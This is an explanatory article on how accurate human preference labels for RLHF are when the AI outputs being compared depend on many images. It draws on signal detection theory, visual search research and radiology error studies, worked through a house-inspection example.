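# Reliability of human preference labels for AI outputs based on many images

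## What a preference label is and how its accuracy is measured

A preference label is a person's recorded choice of the better of two answers an AI model gives to the same request. The person choosing is called an annotator. Developers collect many of these labels and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that scores outputs. They then train the first model to produce outputs that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is useful because people can often recognise a good answer even when nobody can write a formula for one. It relies on annotators having seen enough to know which answer is better, which is less likely when the answers describe dozens or hundreds of images.

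*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the method into modern AI with an experiment that gave annotators very little to look at. Contractors watched pairs of video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one to two seconds long, and chose the clip that showed the better behaviour. They could also call the clips equally good, or say that they could not compare them, which kept the pair out of the data. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. Developers of language models still use pairs, but annotators often mark a point on a scale of five or eight steps from "A is much better" to "B is much better" (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers may then reduce the mark to a plain A or B before they train the reward model.

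Suppose a model receives 40 inspection photographs of a house and has to summarise the building's condition. Answer A reports a ceiling stain that is visible only in photo 31. Answer B says there is no water damage, and it reads better. The correct label is A. Both answers are grounded outputs, meaning that their correctness depends on what the supplied images show, so an annotator can't determine the correct label from the text alone. An annotator who finds the stain can label the pair at once, but ruling it out requires checking all 40 photographs, unless Answer A gives the photo number. Three to five seconds, as in the 2017 experiment, would leave about a tenth of a second per photograph. An annotator who stops early without seeing the stain has two reasons to choose B, since B reads better and A seems to have invented a defect.

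### From labels to a reward model

The reward model gives each answer a number, here r_A and r_B. Most developers turn the two numbers into a probability with the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The formula assumes that each answer has a positive strength p and that A wins with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e^r and dividing the numerator and denominator by p_A gives the version above. Lambert points out that only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of 3 and 1 give A a 0.88 probability of winning, as do scores of 102 and 100, while equal scores give 0.5.

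Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the data as probable as possible. It does this by minimising a loss, which for each pair is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). If the model currently scores A two points above B, a label of A produces a loss of 0.13 and a label of B a loss of 2.13. To reduce the larger loss, training lowers A's score relative to B's. In the house example, a label of B therefore shifts the scores in favour of the answer that leaves out the stain. The effect on the trained model depends on how common such labels are and whether they tend to favour the same kind of answer.

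Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that the annotator answers at random 10 per cent of the time, because people make some mistakes however obvious the choice is. The predicted probability then becomes 0.9 × σ(r_A − r_B) + 0.05, which cannot exceed 95 per cent. A constant allowance for random errors, which affect both answers equally, does not correct for an overlooked stain, because that error always counts against the answer that mentions the stain.

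### Accuracy and agreement

The accuracy of a set of labels is the share that match the correct label. Computing it requires knowing the correct labels, which preference data seldom include. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) lists what an analyst can typically observe in such data: the prompt, the candidate responses and the choice between them. An analyst cannot tell from these whether the annotator opened photo 31. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgements that people make under instructions and time pressure, unlike the labels of a mathematical dataset, and warns that an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Such an annotator would favour answer B, which flatly denies any water damage. As Lambert notes, the chosen answer is often only the better of the two, so answer A could contain other mistakes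 and still be the correct choice.

Testing whether annotators are consistent may reveal some bad labels, but it can miss those caused by overlooked evidence. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) propose consistency tests such as showing the same person the same item in a later session or wording it differently. They worry that many labels reflect no settled preference, especially on questions of value. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from the data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. They accept that comparisons with a clear difference in quality are probably sounder. The house example is similar to those comparisons in that there is a fact to be right about, but an annotator who has not seen the stain may genuinely prefer B and choose it again next week.

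A repeat test would expose the mistake only when the same person does not overlook the same thing again. In experiments reported in *Errors in visual search* (Li, Wolfe and Hulleman, 2025), people looked for a letter T among Ls and saw each display twice. If misses occur at random, the chance of missing the target both times is the product of the two chances, so a miss rate of 30 per cent each time gives 9 per cent. If people always miss the target in the same displays, the figure stays at 30 per cent. Misses were essentially random when the letters were clearly visible, but a mixture of the two kinds when the displays were harder. If the same holds for photographs, a second look by the same annotator would recover an obvious stain more reliably than a faint one.

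Dataset builders more often bring in a second person and report inter-annotator agreement, that is, how often independent annotators give the same label. The plain percentage can flatter them, because two people who both favour B will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa (κ), which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formula as

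κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P_o is the observed proportion of agreement and P_e the proportion to expect by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and negative values mean less than chance.

In a hypothetical example, two annotators label 100 pairs of house summaries, each pair with its own set of photographs. The correct label is A for 50 pairs and B for the other 50. In 20 of the pairs where A is correct, the proof appears in only one photograph, as it does in photo 31. Annotator 1 misses that photograph all 20 times and chooses B, but labels the other 80 pairs correctly. Annotator 2 finds it every time and labels all 100 pairs correctly.

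| | Annotator 2 chooses A | Annotator 2 chooses B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 chooses A | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Annotator 1 chooses B | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 80 pairs, so P_o is 0.80. By chance both would choose A with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and both would choose B with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, which makes P_e 0.50. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

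Suppose annotator 2 is replaced by someone who overlooks the same 20 photographs as annotator 1. Both now choose A for the same 30 pairs and B for the same 70, so P_o is 1, P_e is 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58, and κ is 1. But both are wrong on 20 pairs, including the house with the stained ceiling. Replacing the careful annotator raised κ from 0.60 to 1 but lowered the two annotators' average accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent.

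*Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) warns against this confusion of agreement with correctness, though the shared error it discusses is annotators misreading the guidelines in the same way. It describes the usual safeguard of checking a sample of the labels on which annotators agree against what the data were meant to capture. For the house, that check only works if the checker searches all 40 photographs. Adding more annotators and taking the majority vote does not solve the problem either. A majority vote approaches the right answer when errors scatter around it, but three people who all stop at photo 20 will make the same error and vote for B.

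Kappa can also mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two annotators record whether each of 100 photo sets shows water damage. Both say no to 90 sets, and in the other ten, each annotator says yes five times while the other says no. They agree on 90 per cent of the sets, but the agreement expected by chance is 90.5 per cent, so κ is about −0.05. Silveira and Siqueira (2022), in *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, calculated κ and ten other coefficients for every possible 2×2 table with up to 68 observations, more than a million tables, and found κ unreliable for lopsided ones. They prefer two less familiar coefficients, Holley and Guilford's G and Gwet's AC1. G is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the total, which is 0.80 here. These coefficients fix the problem with measuring agreement, but they don't measure accuracy.

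### Hits, misses and false alarms

The choice between A and B depends on whether the photographs show water damage, so an annotator who misjudges this can choose the wrong label. The judgment has four possible results: a hit (reporting damage that is there), a miss (failing to notice damage that is there), a false alarm (reporting damage that is not there), and a correct rejection (reporting no damage when there is none). The hit rate H is the share of damaged houses that the annotator reports as damaged. The false-alarm rate F is the share of undamaged houses that the annotator reports as damaged.

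Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse such judgements, separates ability from caution. It assumes that each set of photographs gives the annotator a certain strength of evidence for damage. The strengths for damaged and undamaged houses form two overlapping bell curves, and the annotator says "damage" whenever the evidence passes a cut-off. Two numbers describe the result, and *Mistaking imagination for reality*, a 2021 study of perception, gives them in the standard form:

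d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the centre of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves, so it measures how well the person separates damaged houses from undamaged ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off. A positive value means the person needs a lot of evidence to report damage and leans towards reporting none.

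An annotator who examines 100 damaged and 100 undamaged houses might report damage in 70 of the first group and 10 of the second. The hit rate H is then 0.70 and the false-alarm rate F is 0.10, with z-values of 0.52 and −1.28. Sensitivity, d′, is 0.52 + 1.28 = 1.80 to within rounding, and the criterion, c, is −½ × (0.52 − 1.28) = 0.38. If a colleague scores 84 hits and 21 false alarms, d′ is again 1.80 but c is −0.09. The colleague distinguishes damaged from undamaged houses equally well but reports damage more readily, which cuts misses from 30 to 16 and raises false alarms from 10 to 21. Overall accuracy hardly differs, at 80 and 81.5 per cent, but the difference in misses matters a great deal to someone who wants the training data to reflect damage such as stains.

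A hit rate of 1 or a false-alarm rate of 0 makes z infinite, so researchers adjust such rates slightly before calculating; the 2021 study added half a case to the relevant count. Medical papers also use "sensitivity" differently, to mean the hit rate alone, as Wolfe (2016) notes in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. A radiologist can raise that rate just by reporting more abnormalities.

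An annotator with good eyesight may also have a low hit rate because they inspect too few of the images. The share they inspect, called coverage, limits the hit rate. If the damage shows in only one of the 40 photographs, and is equally likely to be in any of them, an annotator who opens 20 and never guesses will find, on average, at most half of the damaged houses.

### Looking without finding

No published experiment appears to have varied the number of images behind an answer and measured the accuracy of the resulting preference labels, so evidence about misses has to come from radiology and laboratory studies of visual search. Both fields have a ground truth to score people against, because experimenters place the targets or specialists establish which scans contain an abnormality. Both also have decades of error measurements. *Satisfaction of search*, a 2026 paper, reports that the rate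 of missed breast cancers has been 10 to 20 per cent since the early 1990s.

Establishing ground truth in radiology still takes work. Wolfe says that it is surprisingly hard to get a group of radiologists to agree that a normal chest X-ray contains nothing suspicious, and that researchers may never learn of a patient whose disease was missed.

In 1978 Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody published a study that tracked clinicians' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, which are small round spots that may be cancer. They sorted the misses by what the eyes had done:

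- In a search error, the eyes never land on the target. The annotator does not open photo 31, or opens it and never looks at the ceiling.
- In a recognition error, the eyes land on the target briefly and move on. The annotator's gaze passes over the stain and nothing registers.
- In a decision error, the person looks at the target for some time and still does not report it. The annotator studies the mark and takes it for a shadow.

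*A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) reports that a threshold of 600 milliseconds, with the gaze within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, separated a brief look from a long one. About 30 per cent of the misses were search errors, 25 per cent recognition errors and 45 per cent decision errors. Clinicians had therefore looked at more than two thirds of the nodules they missed.

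These shares do not apply directly to other material. According to Wolfe, the three kinds of error are traditionally thought to be about equally common across studies of bone, breast and lung images. For mammography, *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream*, a 2025 paper, cites estimates that 24 to 36 per cent of missed targets were in areas the radiologist never searched. Decision errors hardly occurred in the letter displays of Li and colleagues, because a T is hard to mistake for an L when looked at properly. A faint brown patch on a ceiling is more open to interpretation than a letter, and it may be in a photograph that nobody opens, so house inspections could well produce all three kinds of error in different proportions.

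Sorting the errors involves some guesswork. Brunyé and colleagues point out that a long look doesn't prove recognition, because the person may be struggling to make out the target. Other researchers have set the cutoff between recognition and decision errors at 1,000 milliseconds, which reclassifies some decision errors as recognition errors even though people's behavior is the same. Whether someone counts as never having looked at a target also depends on how far from the point of gaze it can be detected. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, cite one study in which the useful radius for lung nodules was 3.5 degrees and another in which detection fell by half at 5 degrees.

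Annotation software can log which photographs a person opened. This would expose the plainest search errors, but it would not show when an annotator had a stain on the screen and overlooked it. Asking people what they looked at is less useful than one might expect. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which observers searched a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought they had looked. Their answers were no more accurate than their guesses about where somebody else would have looked.

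## Laboratory search: more items, rarer targets and several targets

Even if an annotator looks carefully at all 40 photographs of the house, the stain in photo 31 is harder to report correctly than it would be if that photo were the only one. The other 39 contain shadows, old varnish and dirty plaster, any of which may look more like water damage than a faint stain does. An annotator who reported every suspicious mark would report damage in almost every house. To avoid that, they must require stronger evidence as the set grows, and the real stain may not meet that standard.

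The set size is the number of items a person must search, and the set-size effect is the loss of speed or accuracy as that number grows. A common explanation applies signal detection theory to each item separately. Eckstein, Thomas and colleagues (2000), in *A signal detection model predicts the effects of set size*, assume that each item gives its own fluctuating evidence and that the observer bases the decision on the strongest evidence in the display. That evidence sometimes comes from a distractor, meaning any item other than the target.

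### More photographs, more chances of a false alarm

An annotator who has to decide whether a house is damaged can follow a similar rule and report damage if at least one photograph gives evidence above a cut-off, λ. *Attentional Control via Parallel Target-Templates in Dual-Target Search* gives the false-alarm rate F and the hit rate H for such a rule with n items:

F = 1 − Φ(λ)^n

H = 1 − Φ(λ − d′) × Φ(λ)^(n−1)

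Φ(λ) is the share of a bell curve below the cut-off λ, so it is the chance that a photograph showing no damage stays below the cut-off. The annotator avoids a false alarm on an undamaged house only if all n photographs stay below it, which has probability Φ(λ)^n when they vary independently. The annotator misses a damaged house only if the photograph with the stain and the other n − 1 all stay below the cut-off.

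Suppose d′ is 3 for each photograph, which means the annotator detects stains well. Eckstein and colleagues calculate that someone with this d′ would correctly pick the damaged photograph out of two 98 per cent of the time. With a single photograph, a cut-off of 1.64 keeps false alarms at 5 per cent, and the evidence from a damaged photograph exceeds it 91 per cent of the time. If the annotator kept the same cut-off for 40 photographs, the false-alarm rate for the whole set would be 1 − 0.95^40, or 87 per cent. To bring it back to 5 per cent, the annotator must raise the cut-off to 3.02, so that each undamaged photograph has only a 0.13 per cent chance of exceeding it. But the average evidence from a damaged photograph is 3, so it now exceeds the cut-off only 49 per cent of the time.

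| Photographs | Cut-off that keeps false alarms at 5% | Chance that the stain exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 91% |
| 5 | 2.32 | 75% |
| 10 | 2.57 | 67% |
| 20 | 2.80 | 58% |
| 40 | 3.02 | 49% |
| 100 | 3.28 | 39% |

The formula for H gives 52 per cent for 40 photographs, slightly more than the figure in the table. The difference comes from annotators who overlook the stain but still reach the right verdict because they mistake a shadow in another photograph for damage.

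These misses happen even though the annotator inspects every photograph, so they come on top of the misses that follow from incomplete coverage.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how obvious the damage is. Going from one photograph to 40 lowers the hit rate from 99.8 to 93 per cent when d′ is 4.5, and from 64 to 15 per cent when d′ is 2. *Visual Search and Attention* (Verghese, 2001) illustrates the same contrast with tilted lines, for an observer who must say which of two displays contains the target. When the target's tilt differs greatly from the other lines', the predicted accuracy is 99.9 per cent with one line in each display and 99.6 per cent with 32. When the tilts are similar, it falls from 92 per cent with one line to 78 per cent with eight and 68 per cent with 32. The two answers in a preference pair describe the same photographs, so the yes-or-no figures in the table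 are closer to the annotator's problem than the two-display figures are.

Targets are harder to find in complicated images. Eckstein and colleagues extended the model to targets that no single feature distinguishes. A ceiling stain is brown, but so are wooden beams, and it is on a ceiling, but so are many shadows. Each distractor differs from the target on only one feature, so an observer who adds up the evidence from both features gets noise from both but a difference from only one. This divides d′ by √2. A d′ of 3 becomes 2.12, and the chance of catching the stain among 40 photographs falls from 49 to 19 per cent. A different rule for combining the features gives a smaller loss. Verghese adds that search also becomes harder when the distractors vary more among themselves, as the contents of house photographs do.

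People seem to search in roughly this way, at least in simple displays. The model of Eckstein and colleagues accurately predicted how well people found targets defined by contrast and orientation. Its main rival, high-threshold theory, holds that a distractor never gives enough evidence to pass for a target. If that were true, extra undamaged photographs would not make someone who looked at them all less accurate. *The psychophysics of visual search* (2000) compared the two accounts across several kinds of experiment and found almost all the results inconsistent with high-threshold theory. In one experiment from *Gaze in Visual Search Is Guided More Efficiently by Positive Cues*, people missed more targets as the displays grew, but their accuracy on displays without a target stayed the same. People who raise their cut-off to keep false alarms steady would produce this pattern, though people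 who stop early would produce much the same one.

False alarms in a large set can also be convincing, because they come from whichever of the many harmless marks look most like stains. *When Seeing Is Misleading* (Gross, 2006) describes research in which clutter led people to make errors with high confidence. Asking annotators how sure they are may therefore not reveal the bad labels.

The 49 per cent is an illustration, not a forecast, because nobody has measured d′ for stains in house photographs. The calculation also leaves out two effects that work in opposite directions. Photographs of a house overlap, so the same stain may be visible in three of them, which gives the annotator three chances to see it. The model also holds constant everything that affects how well a person sees a single item, including viewing time. But an annotator with ten minutes for the whole job has less time per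 photograph when there are more of them, so d′ would probably fall.

Even a few photographs take a while to search. Kaur, Hooge and Albonico (2025), in *Comparing Visual Search Efficiency Across Different Facial Characteristics*, showed people two, four or six photographs of faces and asked whether one differed from the rest. Each additional face added 169 milliseconds to the search when the faces differed in ethnicity and 334 milliseconds when they differed in identity, compared with 20 to 60 milliseconds per item for simpler material. At the slowest of these rates, searching 40 faces would take more than 13 seconds, and annotators have to do more than compare photographs with each other.

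### When the evidence is rarely there

Prevalence is the share of cases that contain what a person is looking for. Laboratory experiments usually set it at 50 per cent, but in breast cancer screening it is well below 1 per cent. In preference data it might be the share of pairs in which a photograph contradicts one of the answers, and it will vary widely between datasets.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published the founding experiment on prevalence in visual search in 2005. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) gives its main result as a rise in misses from 7 to 30 per cent when the experimenters cut prevalence from 50 to 1 per cent. Later experiments found this low-prevalence effect with simulated baggage X-rays, driving hazards and medical images.

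Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, explain the effect with two thresholds: how much evidence a person needs before identifying an item as the target, and how long they search before answering that there is no target. When targets are rare, people need more evidence and quit sooner. An annotator who has seen 50 sound houses in a row may dismiss the mark in photo 31 as a shadow, or may close the set at photo 20 and never see it. In their data, the evidence criterion and the time people took to answer "absent" varied with prevalence, but sensitivity and the time people took to find a target that was there did not.

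The quitting threshold also depends on set size. According to *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance*, larger sets of distractors lead people to give up before they find the target. Reaction times therefore rise less steeply with set size than they would if people stayed as accurate. Error rates stay stable as the set grows when people are guaranteed that a target is present and only have to locate or identify it. Annotators have no such guarantee, since most photo sets may contain nothing that decides the label.

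Researchers disagree about how much quitting explains why people miss rare targets. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, point out that someone monitoring a continuously changing display has no separate trials to quit, so a lower quitting threshold cannot directly explain their misses. Their account may fit security guards better than annotators, because annotators decide when to stop looking at a set of photographs.

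It can be reasonable to become stricter when targets are rare. If an annotator has a d′ of 3 for the photo set as a whole and wants to make as few mistakes as possible, the best criterion when half the houses have damage is c = 0, which gives 7 per cent misses and 7 per cent false alarms. When only 1 per cent have damage, it is c = ln(99)/3 = 1.53. Out of 10,000 houses, 100 of them damaged, the annotator would make about 51 misses and 12 false alarms. Keeping c at 0 would cut the misses to 7 but produce about 660 false alarms. The stricter annotator is right about 99.4 per cent of the houses but overlooks half the damaged ones, so high overall accuracy is weak evidence that people notice rare errors.

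*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is the largest synthesis of this research. It combines 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, of low target prevalence (1 to 30 per cent) with medium prevalence (40 to 60 per cent). It reports Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. For the criterion, g was −1.80 (95 per cent confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), which is very large by the standards of psychology. The minus sign means that people demanded more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare. For sensitivity, g was 0.13 (−0.11 to 0.37). This interval includes zero, so rarity did not reliably make people worse at telling targets from distractors.

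The shift grew by about 0.05 for each percentage point of difference in prevalence. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between medical images and the other materials they could compare, or between novices and professionals, so experience alone may not protect an annotator from the shift.

The true shift may be smaller than 1.80. Studies with less precise estimates reported larger shifts, which would happen if small studies with weak results tended to go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the experiments are a more likely cause. They could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because the rest lacked the necessary data. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size, since their prediction interval, which estimates where the result of a new study would fall, is entirely below zero, from −3.50 to −0.10.

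### Searching without feedback

The meta-analysis's most important result for annotation is that the shift was about 0.97 larger in experiments that told people after every trial whether they were right than in experiments without feedback. The interval is wide, from 0.08 to 1.86, and the comparison is between different studies that may have differed in other ways. Caruso and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, most feedback confirms that nothing was there, which strengthens the habit of saying so. Feedback summaries at the end of a block of trials made no reliable difference, but all the evidence on them came from one publication.

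*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) tested feedback more directly. Cox, who also co-wrote the meta-analysis, had people look for a T among Ls in blocks where either 80 or 20 per cent of displays contained a T. The 106 participants who received feedback after each trial missed more targets when these were rare, and spent less time on displays without one. Among the 98 participants without feedback, prevalence had no reliable effect on misses or on time spent on those displays, but they made more false alarms when targets were rare. Cox suggests that people who find few targets and get no feedback may believe they are missing some, and so become readier to report one.

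Annotators of preference data seldom learn after each pair whether they chose correctly, because usually nobody knows the correct label. The jump from 7 to 30 per cent therefore may not apply to them. They might miss fewer rare stains than the classic experiments suggest, and might even report stains that are not there. In the house example, such false reports would favour answers that mention damage, whereas misses favour answers that leave it out.

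Rarity may still do harm when people get no feedback. Cox's rare targets appeared in a fifth of the displays, while most of the low-prevalence conditions in the meta-analysis were between 2 and 5 per cent. The effect also occurs in clinics, where radiologists do not find out immediately whether a mammogram contained cancer. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) compared experts' reading of the same cancers in the clinic and in a test where cancers were common. The experts missed 30 per cent of them in the clinic and 12 per cent in the test, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a news summary of the study. The two settings differ in more than prevalence, but radiologists know from training and experience that cancer is rare. An annotator could form a similar expectation from written instructions or from a long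 run of pairs in which the photographs did not matter.

People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item in luggage. They found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Annotators who expect models to make mistakes may likewise spot the usual ones but overlook a type that comes up once in a thousand answers.

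Misleading feedback can push the criterion the other way. Kunar and colleagues asked people without medical training to look for cancers in 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained one. After each block, they told participants in one group that they were missing about 40 per cent of the cancers and that most people missed 20 per cent, regardless of how they had actually done. That group then missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback but raised more false alarms, and its sensitivity was no better. In a second experiment, the feedback exaggerated both kinds of error in the hope of reducing both, but misses did not fall and false alarms rose again. Warning annotators that they overlook too much could likewise lead them to miss fewer targets but mark more that aren't there.

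Changing the question seems more promising. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, the experimenters asked people to pick the item most similar to a target on every trial, whether or not the display contained one, instead of asking whether a target was present. This greatly reduced the low-prevalence effect in three experiments with about 40 adults each. Annotators could similarly be required to pick the photograph that looks most like water damage before choosing between the answers, though they would still need to decide whether it shows a stain or a shadow.

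### "Find any error" and "check this claim"

So far the annotator has looked for one thing, water damage. A real comparison of two house summaries might depend on a cracked window, a missing smoke alarm or the number of bedrooms. *Attentional Control via Parallel Target-Templates in Dual-Target Search* includes a model in which people looking for two targets at once compare every item with two templates, or mental descriptions of a target, so the n in the formulas becomes 2n. For 40 photographs with a d′ of 3 and false alarms at 5 per cent, looking for two kinds of defect lowers the chance of catching the stain from 49 to 41 per cent. If the same rule holds for ten kinds, there are 400 comparisons and the chance falls to 26 per cent.

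This doesn't account for how well defined each target is. "Anything wrong with the windows", for example, is much vaguer than "a crack in the kitchen window". In *How did I miss that?*, Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill (2017) studied what happens when people look for vague and precise targets together. They wanted to imitate a known problem in which a radiologist checks an X-ray for pneumonia, correctly rules it out and overlooks a lung cancer in the same image. In each experiment, 12 people memorised three specific objects, such as one particular rabbit, and three broad categories, such as furniture. They then searched displays of up to 16 objects for any of the six. Researchers call this hybrid search because people search both the display and their memory.

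When the two types of target were equally common, people missed 9 per cent of the specific targets and 27 per cent of the broad ones. In the second experiment, 10 per cent of the displays contained a broad target and 40 per cent contained a specific one. People now missed 37.5 per cent of the broad targets and 5 per cent of the specific ones. When the experimenters reversed these proportions, people missed 14 per cent of the broad targets and 17 per cent of the specific ones, which is not a reliable difference. Targets were easier to miss when they were either rare or broad, and much easier to miss when they were both.

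Wolfe and colleagues suspect that the quitting threshold explains these misses. People seem to learn from experience how long a successful search takes, so if they keep finding specific objects quickly, they may stop too early to find the broad categories. Participants had to show that they knew all six targets before they began, so they did not miss targets because they had never thought to look for them. They also got feedback after every trial, so the 37.5 per cent may overstate what rarity would do to annotators. That caveat applies less well to the gap between 9 and 27 per cent, because the two types of target were equally common in that comparison.

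Looking for any error in two summaries resembles searching for broad, rare targets. Checking whether photo 31 shows a ceiling stain is closer to searching for a specific object, and the annotator no longer has to search the other 39 photographs. In the signal-detection model, this raises the chance of catching the stain from 49 per cent, or 26 per cent with ten kinds of defect, to 91 per cent. Asking models to name the photograph behind each claim might therefore help annotators more than asking annotators to look harder.

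The benefit in practice would probably be smaller than the difference between 5 and 37.5 per cent, because the specific targets in the experiment were exact pictures that people had memorised, whereas an annotator has only a description in words. Williams and Drew (2019), in *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, note that people search best when they have seen a picture of the target, and less well when they have only a word or a category.

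Some claims, such as answer B's denial of any water damage, also can't be narrowed down to one photograph. If an answer never mentions water, the annotator has no claim to check. Checking claims one by one should therefore catch invented defects more often than omitted ones. Annotators who worked only this way could end up preferring answers that say little.

### After the first find

Both summaries of a house may contain mistakes, and the photographs may show several defects. In such cases, a person who has found one problem, such as a fracture in a medical image, becomes less likely to find a second. Radiologists call this "satisfaction of search". Tuddenham gave it that name in 1962, supposing that people feel satisfied with their first find and stop looking too soon.

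Later work undermined that explanation but not the finding. Wolfe and colleagues say that Kevin Berbaum and others showed in 1991 that rapid quitting was not the cause. Williams and Drew write more cautiously that research has cast doubt on early quitting and that these errors probably have several causes. Adamo, Cain and Mitroff proposed in 2013 that finding a target briefly uses up the attention a person needs to notice the next one. Many researchers now prefer the name "subsequent search misses", which doesn't imply a particular cause. The cause matters for annotation because the remedies differ. Making people search for longer would help if they quit too soon, but someone whose attention lapsed while viewing a photo would need to go back to it.

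The effect does not appear in every search with several targets. In their third experiment, Wolfe and colleagues put specific and broad targets in the same displays and asked people to click on every target they found. When a display had only one target, people found 96.4 per cent of the specific objects and 63.4 per cent of the broad ones. If finding one target doesn't affect finding the other, people should find both in 0.964 × 0.634, or about 61 per cent, of the displays that contain one of each, and they found both in 61.6 per cent. When a display had two broad targets, people found both 57 per cent of the time, compared with the 42 per cent expected by the same calculation, perhaps because finding the first reminded them to look for more. These displays held at most 12 objects, far fewer than the details in 40 photographs.

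Asking for a preference label may lead people to stop early even without satisfaction of search. Participants in these experiments had to report every target, but an annotator only has to say which answer is better. Suppose answer A also describes the front door as blue, and photo 3 shows that it is green. An annotator who notices this has a reason to choose B, and may do so without going on to photo 31, where the stain shows that B's mistake is more serious.

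## Radiologists reading image stacks and working at speed

A radiologist reading a CT scan has much the same task as the annotator with 40 photographs. The scanner produces a stack of images called slices, each showing a thin layer of the body. The radiologist scrolls through them one at a time, looking for something that may be visible on only a few. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) reports an error rate of about 33 per cent for images that contain an abnormality, with no improvement in seven decades. In ordinary practice, which includes normal images, the rate is about 4 per cent.

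Many of these errors are misses. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* (Iannessi, Beaumont and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a classification by Kim and Mansfield in which 42 per cent of errors were visible findings that the radiologist did not report. Another 22 per cent were misses after the radiologist had found something else. Kim and Mansfield studied examinations in which an error had delayed the diagnosis, so their sample probably contained more misses than usual. Hospital records also don't show whether the radiologist looked where the finding was. An eye tracker is needed to record that.

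### Small targets in large stacks

A conventional mammogram flattens the breast into one picture, in which dense tissue can hide a tumour. Digital breast tomosynthesis takes X-rays from several angles and reconstructs a stack of 50 to 90 slices, which separates the overlapping tissue. Klein's doctoral thesis, *Understanding and Mitigating Search Errors in 3D Volumetric Images* (2024), cites evidence that this improves the early detection of cancer.

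In 2021, Miguel Lago, Miguel Eckstein and colleagues published an experiment that tested whether a stack helps people find every kind of target. Observers searched single images and stacks for either a small, bright dot or a larger, blurred blob. The dot resembled a microcalcification, a speck of calcium that can be an early sign of breast cancer, and the blob resembled a tumour. Some of the images and stacks were made of computer-generated noise and others of simulated breast tissue.

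Lago and colleagues also analyzed the noise images with a Bayesian ideal observer, a calculation that makes the best possible use of the information in an image. They analyzed the simulated breasts with a convolutional neural network, a common type of image-recognition model. Both systems were more accurate with stacks than with single images, so the stacks contained more evidence about the targets. People also found large targets more often in stacks, according to *Three-Dimensional Disadvantage*, a UC Santa Barbara news article about the study. But they missed many small targets that they would have found easily in a single image. Twelve radiologists who searched realistic simulated breasts also had high miss rates for small targets in stacks, so professional training did not solve the problem.

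The eye-tracking data may explain this result. People looked over most of the picture when they had a single image, but with a stack they moved their eyes less and relied more on peripheral vision, which is poor at fine detail. They could still notice a large blob some way from where they were looking, but a dot was hard to see unless they looked almost straight at it.

The observers also overestimated how much of the stacks they had searched. They examined about half of the search area but reported exploring more than 80 per cent, according to UC Santa Barbara. Klein notes that their estimates for single images were much closer to the eye-tracking record. An annotator may therefore sincerely report checking all 40 photographs after looking at only part of them.

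When Lago and colleagues instructed people to search for longer, 75 per cent of the small-target misses disappeared and false positives did not increase. The extra time seems to have let people see targets they had never looked at before, since false positives should have increased if they had only become readier to say "present". Eckstein, Lago and Abbey (2018), in *Evaluation of search strategies for microcalcifications and masses in 3D images*, also found that scanning the slices made simulated microcalcifications easier to detect, but it took five times as long. Scanning made little difference to the detection of larger masses.

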